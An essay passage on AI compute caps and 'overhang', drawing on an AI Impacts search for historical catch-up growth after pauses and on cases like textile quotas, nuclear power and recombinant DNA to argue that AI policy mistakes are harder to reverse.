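If pausing a technology usually led to catch-up growth, the history of other technologies should contain examples. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for them for AI Impacts. The search covered several hundred graphs from two collections, a database of costs and production with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies of technological progress. Heninger looked for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and growth then sped up, returning to the old trend, because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime.

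Only the land speed record came close. It stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and rose little until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines in the meantime, and once they put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite return to the old trend, though, and then paused again. Optical cables showed a similar pattern, but they paused because the next generation needed three technical improvements at once. Heninger also looked at alcohol after Prohibition in the United States and found no sign that its cost fell suddenly, though good price data were not available.

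Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a banned field. A pause may also slow progress in a banned technology's inputs if that technology was a main source of demand for them. That could apply to AI chips in a long pause, but less so in a short one, because new hardware has long lead times.

Some readers of the post were not persuaded, and one argued that external pauses in important technologies are so rare that a search could hardly find many overhangs. This is a serious weakness because Heninger does not count how many of the graphs contained such a pause. If only a handful did, the lack of clear examples is weak evidence of how often a pause leads to catch-up growth.

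The same reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold, counting small carriers as a fraction of large ones. Heninger found the available data on naval tonnage too unreliable to settle the question. A commenter with more knowledge of naval history pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The case therefore does not show what happens when a limit simply ends.

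Another reader suggested studying patents, since the price of an input may fall suddenly when its patent expires. That would be a useful test because the expiry date is known in advance and does not depend on a war. A third reader thought deep learning already provided examples, since researchers quickly beat earlier results whenever better hardware let them try larger versions of known methods.

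Nuclear power shows why a restart might be slow. Heninger notes that supporters of looser regulation hope for perhaps a tenfold fall in construction costs, far less than the fall that a return to the 1960s trend would bring. One reader replied that better reactor designs have accumulated unused, but the workforce and supply chains have shrunk, so growth would be slow at first and faster later. This prediction is close to Stein-Perlman's resume model, in which developers restart from where they stopped.

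AI Impacts searched mainly for sudden improvements in how well a technology works or how cheaply people can make it. The textile quotas limited how much factories could sell of goods they already knew how to make. A compute cap limits both improvements in AI models and the use of existing chips. Because the chips already exist when the cap rises, a larger training run can begin almost at once, just as Chinese clothing exports could rise quickly in 2005. The search gives some reason to expect that the resulting models would not fully catch up, but much less reason to expect that stored chips would stay unused.

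### Mistakes that governments could correct

The governments in these cases could correct most of their mistakes. When milk prices fell, the EU took 336,000 tonnes of skimmed milk powder off the market in 2016 and sold most of it later. The Dutch reduced their dairy herd, and the United States and the EU restricted Chinese textiles again within a year. Mistakes with recombinant DNA might have been harder to correct, because nobody could have recalled a dangerous germ that had escaped and spread, but experience showed that the risk was minimal. None of these activities carried a risk of irreversible harm comparable to the one people fear from advanced AI, since lowering a compute cap would not recover a stolen model or undo an AI takeover.

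The activities restricted in these earlier cases also did not speed up their own progress. Producing more milk does not help farmers breed better cows in half the time, and exporting more shirts does not speed up the design of new factories. Recombinant DNA gave biologists better tools, but people still had to plan and carry out each experiment, so a committee that revised its rules every three months could keep up. AI, by contrast, already helps build its successors. At the pace METR estimated in March 2025, AI time horizons would grow about sixfold in the 18 months that NIH took to act on the 1977 workshop's findings.

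A slow procedure would therefore be more dangerous for AI than it was for biology, especially if new evidence called for a stricter limit. The EU took five months to negotiate new limits on Chinese textiles after the old ones ended. A government that raises a compute cap may not have five months, so it would need to establish its right to reverse the increase beforehand.
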